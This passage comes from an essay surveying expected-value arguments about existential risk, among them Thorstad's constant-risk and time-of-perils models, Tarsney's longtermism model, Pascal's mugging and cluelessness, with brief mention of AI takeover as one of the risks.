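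The Center on Long-Term Risk's other main programme is DiGiovanni's work on bargaining, which includes tests of whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. People outside the organisation also study safe Pareto improvements. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026) featured a March seminar on them by a doctoral student at the University of Texas. The field is still small. The Center wanted to raise $400,000 for its 2026 plans, and its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that a shortage of researchers was holding back the bargaining work.

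## Expected-value models and whether large numbers should decide

Bostrom claims that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. This assumes that a civilisation that survives its early dangers can use the stars for as long as they last. If it faced equally serious dangers every century, it would probably die out long before it filled a galaxy, and saving it once would achieve much less.

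### If the risk never falls

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad explores this possibility with a simple model that Ord devised. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same chance of extinction, r. Nothing after extinction has any value. Since the chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

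If the risk of extinction is 20 percent in every century, the expected value of the whole future is only that of four centuries like this one, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1 percent.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in later centuries. Surviving this century secures v plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The cut raises the chance of survival by fr, so its value is

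fr × v/r = fv

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion doesn't depend on how high the risk is, because a higher risk leaves more danger to remove but a shorter future to save. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human existence whether it starts at 20 percent or 2 percent, and removing it completely is worth one century. One percentage point is a twentieth of a 20 percent risk, so removing it is worth 0.05v, or about five years of the world as it is.

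Longer-lasting measures do better, though by less than one might expect. If the risk is 20 percent per century, cutting it by a tenth in every future century is worth five-ninths of v, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45v. Thorstad concludes that people who think extinction is very likely undermine their own case that preventing it is enormously valuable.

Later centuries might be worth more than this one. If people spread through space at a steady speed, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time. Thorstad calculates that if value grew at the same rate, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 60.5v with a 20 percent risk per century and 73,505v with a 2 percent risk, so high risk still destroys most of the value. He rejects endless exponential growth as implausible, because at 2.1 percent a year, average income would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

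But value could jump to a high level without growing forever. The Sun gives off about 2 billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from it. Suppose value is proportional to energy, and people finish surrounding the Sun with collectors three centuries from now. Each later century would be worth 2 billion v. Even if the risk were 20 percent in every century, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would be worth about 50 million v. The low figures in the simple model therefore depend on slow growth as well as constant risk.

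A constant risk of 20 percent per century would still rule out most of the cosmic future. Crossing the Milky Way takes at least 1,000 centuries, and the chance of surviving that long would be about one in 10⁹⁷. The loss of billions of galaxies matters in the expected-value calculation only if the risk falls over time.

### A time of perils

According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Suppose the danger lasts N centuries, including this one, and let S be the value of the future after that. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

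fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

The first part is the value the cut adds during the dangerous centuries, which is always less than fv. The second part is the increase in the chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of safety.

If the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.01 percent in every later one, S is 9,999v. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point then adds 0.01v during this century and 99.99v afterwards, a total of 100v. That is 2,000 times the 0.05v in the simple model. The table applies the formula to other cases.

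| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 1 century | 5 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1v | 0.4v | 0.06v | 0.05v |
| 0.1% | 10v | 4v | 0.2v | 0.05v |
| 0.01% | 100v | 41v | 1.5v | 0.05v |

The argument requires the period of danger to be short, not just temporary. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of one weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should spend a great deal on surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die anyway, and might as well enjoy the time left.

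Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan, whose phrase it was, hoped that people would become wise enough to handle their own technology, and Ord hopes that humanity will mature as a whole. Thorstad thinks both accounts lack detail. Greater unity between nations, for instance, seems unlikely to reduce the risk by the factor of 2,000 that the example above requires. China and India each contain more than 15 percent of the world's people, so a government that cared about everyone would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either of theirs does.

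Thorstad rates an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more highly. As societies grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. But the dangers that worry people most, such as engineered diseases and unaligned AI, come mainly from new technology rather than consumption. Technology meant for safety can be dangerous too, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Countries also tend to underspend on protection that mostly benefits others.

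Settling other planets would help against natural disasters, but Ord puts the natural risk over a century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all existential risks. If ten settlements each had an independent 20 percent chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all ten would be one in 10 million. But the risks would not be independent if an AI could travel between the settlements. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligence in control of the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but Thorstad points out that people will not have many such settlements for millennia.

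Another objection to constant risk is that survival is evidence of safety. If two worlds are equally likely, one with a 20 percent risk every century and the other with 0.01 percent, a civilisation that has survived 20 centuries can be about 99 percent sure that it lives in the safer one. This is a good reason to expect survivors to face lower risks, but it doesn't make prevention more valuable. The risk is constant in both worlds, so cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is still worth fv in either. Prevention becomes more valuable only if the dangerous world can turn into a safe one.

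### Whether AI could end the danger

AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of one agent able to manage the risks, but Thorstad deliberately leaves this possibility out of *High risk, low reward*. He mentions it in a footnote and calls the questions it raises too difficult for a single paper. His doubts about wisdom, economics and space settlement therefore largely fail to address the most relevant version of the hypothesis.

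The case for it is that people may face the danger of losing control of a superintelligence only once. If an unaligned AI takes over, humanity can't lose control a second time. If people build a secure, aligned one, it could detect engineered viruses, enforce treaties and stop anyone from building an unaligned rival. Either event could happen this century. Lock-in, discussed earlier, could make the result last for millions of years.

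However, an aligned AI would justify the figure of 100v only if it cut the total risk by a factor of 2,000, including risks nobody has thought of yet, and its successors stayed aligned through every upgrade. A system that merely did what its users asked might help some of them build better weapons. If many companies and governments had such systems, the danger could continue for centuries.

Nobody has to be certain of any of this for it to matter. Let q be the chance that surviving this century leads to the safe future in the example, where survival is worth 10,000v, while otherwise the 20 percent risk continues and survival is worth 5v. Removing one percentage point is then worth

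0.01 × [10,000q + 5(1 − q)]v

This is about 10v if q is 10 percent and about 1v if q is 1 percent. Even the lower figure is 20 times the result of the simple model. If the safe future also included billions of galaxies, a far smaller q would be enough to give values this large. In an online discussion, Thorstad accepted that under many assumptions, even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils would give risk reduction astronomical value.

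All these formulas assume that nothing after a catastrophe has any value. If the AI's civilisation had positive value, they would overstate the benefit of preventing a takeover.

### Three corrections to the arithmetic

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that leading estimates of the value of preventing extinction are often too high by many orders of magnitude.

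The first mistake is confusing risk over the whole future with risk in one period. In 2013 Bostrom supposed that the Earth could support a billion people for a billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. He concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. But a billion years is 10 million centuries. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep existential risk below about two in a million per century. Many people who share Bostrom's concerns put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent, roughly 100,000 times that limit.

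Bostrom's multiplication is correct if the danger ends early and later risk is almost zero. If the later risk is one in 10 million per century, about 63 percent of the expected lives remain. If it is 0.01 percent per century, as assumed above, the same small cut in risk saves about 100,000 lives instead of 100 million. That is still many lives, but the result depends on a prediction about distant centuries that Bostrom does not state.

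The second mistake is to ignore other dangers. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 what it would cost to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 percent. In their most favourable model, spending $250 billion would save a year of life for between 12.5 cents and $5. When Thorstad adds a 20 percent total risk of extinction per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200, because many of the people saved from disease would be lost to another catastrophe. If the spending reduces risk only in this century, the cost is $250 to $1,000. The best health charities save a year of life for about $100.

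The same correction applies to AI. If AI accounted for half of a constant 20 percent risk, eliminating the risk from AI forever would raise the value of the future in the simple model from 4v to 9v. The remaining dangers would prevent any further gain, but an aligned superintelligence that also reduced them could raise the value far more.

The third mistake is to assume that people will fill whatever space they can. MacAskill has described a future with about 5 × 10¹⁶ more people on Earth. But birth rates fall as countries develop, and in most rich countries they have been too low for decades to keep the population steady. Thorstad cites a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that if this pattern continues, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. MacAskill's number is about 2 million times larger. Demographers can't know what families will want in a thousand years, but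 they at least base their projections on how people behave.

Digital minds need not follow human birth rates, because a computer could copy them whenever it had the power and materials. Thorstad acknowledges that a digital population designed to value expansion might come much closer than humans to its maximum size. He adds that anyone who values such populations might then put their safety ahead of human safety, and leaves readers to judge that implication. This is awkward for people who fear an AI takeover, because if humans would leave most of the stars empty while an AI would fill them with minds, population trends reduce the value of the human future but not of the AI's. Supporters of the argument from astronomical stakes therefore need to expect either that people will create digital minds too or that the AI's minds would have little worth.

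### Whether the corrections are large enough

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* accepts that the corrections matter but argues that they are far too small to offset the huge number of possible future lives. It supposes that there is only a 10 percent chance that a state of almost no risk is possible, and only a 10 percent chance that humanity would avoid other disasters for long enough to reach it. These two assumptions divide the value of preventing a catastrophe by 100. If there is only a 1 percent chance that people will try to create as many happy lives as they can, the value is divided by another 100. An estimate of 10⁵² lives would then fall to 10⁴⁸.

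The essay's general point is good. The size of the future stops mattering only if the probability of a future shrinks at least as fast as its value grows. Anyone unsure that it does should give some weight to the possibility that it doesn't, and then the largest futures dominate the average again. But this makes the conclusion depend on the most extreme possibilities. The essay also includes a chance of infinitely many happy minds, which would make every finite estimate irrelevant.

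A commenter under the essay objects that the argument has changed. People first heard that dangerous technology threatened an enormous future. Now they also have to believe that the same technology, used well, could remove nearly all other risk, and that humanity would then choose to grow enormously. Someone who doesn't take the possibility of superintelligence seriously has little reason to accept this version.

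Thorstad calls his approach "shedding zeroes". He thinks several moderate objections might together defeat the argument, whereas critics who rely only on risk aversion or on a particular view of future people often expect one objection to be enough. If preventing extinction looked a trillion times better than the best alternative, three independent objections that each divided its value by 10,000 would remove the advantage. If it looked 10⁴⁰ times better, the same objections would still leave it 10²⁸ times better. The dispute therefore depends heavily on whether people trust the largest estimates enough to start from them.

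### Changing the assumptions together

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, extends the model from constant risk and constant value to 20 combinations of assumptions about the two. The extended model counts in years instead of centuries, lets a measure's effect last for any length of time, and allows the danger to return, for example when people meet hostile aliens.

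The table shows the value of cutting the risk by one ten-thousandth of its level for five years. The unit is the value of one year of the world as it was in 2023.

| Path of risk | Value stays constant | Value grows with the cube of time | Value rises to a high ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.34 | 180 |
| One time of perils | 0.009 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two times of perils | 0.007 | 44,100 | 6,990 |

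During a time of perils, the same small cut in risk is about 6 million times as valuable if the future's value grows cubically as it is if that value stays constant. A second dangerous period lowers the result by less than 20 percent, so the hypothesis does not require that there be only one. Even with constant risk, a future whose value rises to a high maximum is worth protecting, as in the solar collector example.

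The value of reducing risk also depends on how long the reduction lasts. If risk and value stay constant over time, a reduction that lasts 500 years is worth about 300 times as much as one that lasts a year. Muñoz Morán suspects that few measures reduce risk for more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and someone else might have taken the same step later anyway. An aligned AI that kept later AIs under control would be an important exception.

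The results in the table differ by a factor of about 100 million, and the report does not assign probabilities to the scenarios. An average over them would depend mostly on the probability given to cubic growth during a time of perils. The model also leaves out futures with negative value, in which survival would be worse than extinction.

### Whether anyone can affect the distant future

People also predict badly. In some studies of politics and economics, experts have done little better than chance, and forecasts usually get worse as they look further ahead. Tarsney examines this problem in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). Longtermism is the view that what people should do now depends mainly on effects in the far future. Tarsney asks whether, over time, the size of the future grows faster than our ability to influence it shrinks.

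Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. The alternative is work on existential risk, which raises by p the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists 1,000 years from now. The expected value of that work is

p × ∫ [vₑ + vₛ n(t)] e^(−rt) dt

Here vₑ is the yearly value of civilisation on Earth, vₛ is the yearly value of each settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars settled by time t. The rate r is now the yearly rate of events that would cancel the benefit. For example, a later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the spending saved, or another species might have replaced that civilisation had it died out. The factor e^(−rt) is the chance that no such event has happened by time t.

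Tarsney chooses cautious values for the rest, assuming that settlers expand at a tenth of light speed and that each star supports the equivalent of 300 million people. To estimate p, he supposes that if all of humanity worked on survival for 1,000 years, it would raise its chances by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

| Yearly rate of cancelling events | Value compared with health spending, if people settle space | If people stay on Earth |
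|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,200 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |

If people settle space, work on existential risk does better when the rate is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3 percent a century. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, Tarsney considers this towards the high end of plausible rates. If people stay on Earth, the rate must be below about one in 80 million a year, which is very demanding.

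Both thresholds depend on p. Tarsney mentions a 2017 estimate by Benjamin Todd that $100 billion could cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, or a p of 10⁻⁷ per million dollars. Using this value multiplies every figure in the table by 5 million. Work on existential risk would then do about 60 times as much good as health spending, even if people never left Earth and faced a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster every year.

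Thorstad objects to the assumed speed of settlement. Colonists might spend 1,000 years developing a planet before crowding made people want to move on, which would cut the average speed to 0.5% of light speed and lower the threshold to 0.0000145 a year. This describes human migration reasonably well, but it poorly describes machines that launch probes directly at distant stars.

The model must be changed before it can apply to AI takeover. As Tarsney describes the example, an AI that killed everyone and built its own civilisation would count as a success, because the universe would still contain an intelligent civilisation. The condition for success would have to be something like "a civilisation that uses the stars well". The difference might then last longer, since an AI that controlled the stars could prevent other civilisations from replacing it. But vₛ would have to measure how much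 better the human civilisation was than the AI's, which nobody knows.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

Tarsney finds that the case for longtermism becomes much stronger when the model includes uncertainty about its inputs. If settlers surrounded stars with computers full of happy simulated minds, each star might support the equivalent of 10²⁵ people instead of 300 million. Someone who gives this a one-in-a-million chance should expect about 30 billion times as much value per star as someone who rules it out. Practically all of the total then comes from a scenario that the person thinks almost certainly won't happen, and many people distrust this kind of reasoning. In a talk on the paper, Tarsney said that very small probabilities of astronomical payoffs may largely drive the result.

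Bostrom's story of Pascal's mugging shows why this is worrying. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over by magic. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the offer. However unlikely Pascal thinks the mugger is to keep his promise, a large enough reward makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Most people think Pascal should keep his wallet, even if they can't find a mistake in the calculation.

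Refusing a tiny chance of an enormous reward is hard to justify without accepting something else that looks wrong. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine that you are certain to get a good year of life, and someone offers to make the reward billions of times larger if you accept a 1 percent reduction in your chance of getting it. That seems a wonderful trade, and so does the next one on the same terms. After 2,300 trades the reward is unimaginably large, but your chance of getting it is about one in 11 billion. If you would rather have the certain year, either you should have refused one of the trades, giving up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny loss of probability, or your preferences do not form a consistent order.

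Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism, the willingness to chase tiny probabilities of enormous value. One of his arguments is that people who reject it may have to let irrelevant facts affect their decisions. If extra value counts for less once the universe already contains a lot of it, the right choice today could depend on how well people lived in an ancient civilisation that no present act can affect. That result is uncomfortable, but fanaticism also has an uncomfortable result, since it implies giving Pascal's mugger the wallet. Many people will find the mugger's calculation less believable than the principles that seem to support it.

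A rule to ignore very small probabilities does not solve the problem, because large changes are often the sum of small ones. If a billion people each cut the risk of extinction by one in 100 billion, together they would cut it by one percentage point. Under the rule, each of them could dismiss their own contribution as negligible.

People who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more deny that they are in Pascal's position, and a 10 percent risk of everyone dying is indeed large. But a donor or researcher also has to ask how likely their own act is to prevent the catastrophe. That chance may be tiny even when the risk is large.

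The argument needs astronomical numbers of future people only if the available reduction in extinction risk is very small. By Tarsney's figures, $1 million spent on vitamin A supplements saves about 333 lives. If the same sum reduced the risk of everyone dying by 10⁻⁷, as Todd's estimate implies, it would save about 800 people alive today in expectation. At Tarsney's cautious 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, it would save less than a thousandth of a person. The two uses of the money save equal numbers of present people when the reduction is about four in 100 million, so the case for reducing the risk depends on future generations only if the reduction is smaller than that. Nobody has measured how much $1 million actually reduces the risk, and the amount presumably varies greatly between projects.

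A 10 percent chance of catastrophe means a less than 10 percent chance of losing billions of galaxies, because the larger loss also requires that people would otherwise have reached the galaxies and done something good with them. Someone who gives this a 20 percent chance isn't relying on a tiny probability, but someone who gives it one in a trillion and still lets the possible loss outweigh everything else is reasoning much as Pascal did.

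### Not knowing which acts help

Even large probabilities are little use if nobody can tell whether an act will make the future better or worse. Driving to the shops might delay a stranger and so change which children are born for centuries afterwards. Hilary Greaves argues that this ignorance is not a problem when we have no more reason to expect good effects than bad ones, because the possibilities cancel out in expectation. Cases are harder when there are serious reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. She calls our position in such cases "complex cluelessness".

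Much work on AI could either raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. Research that makes AI more reliable may prevent a takeover, but it may also make AI easier to sell and speed up its development. Suppose informed people's estimates of one project's effect range from a one-percentage-point fall in the risk to a half-point rise. Multiplying these estimates by 10⁵² lives increases the possible benefit and the possible harm in the same proportion, so it doesn't help settle who is right.

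Andreas Mogensen considers a rule under which an act is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every reasonable set of probabilities. By that rule, people may fund the project or refuse to. The problem extends to ordinary charity, because saving a child from malaria also has unforeseeable effects over millions of years. Mogensen concludes that people who care most about the long run lack a convincing decision theory that accounts for this uncertainty and still supports their usual priorities.

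Longtermists often answer that existential risk is the exception. People can identify some dangers today, and if the future is probably good, preventing them is probably good too. Thorstad thinks the three mistakes he identifies weaken this answer. If careful writers overlooked three factors that change the result by many orders of magnitude, they have probably overlooked others. Those factors could also raise the value of prevention, so this is more a reason to be less confident in any estimate than to expect a low one. The worry is more serious where a missing factor could make prevention harmful overall. The disputes over suffering and the worth of an AI's civilisation are already about whether human survival would make the distant future better.

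Most moral views allow the reply that 8 billion deaths would be terrible whatever happens in the next billion years. A strict utilitarian longtermist cannot rely on this reply, because on that view the deaths are a negligible part of the total value at stake, and nearly all of the total comes from effects that nobody can predict.
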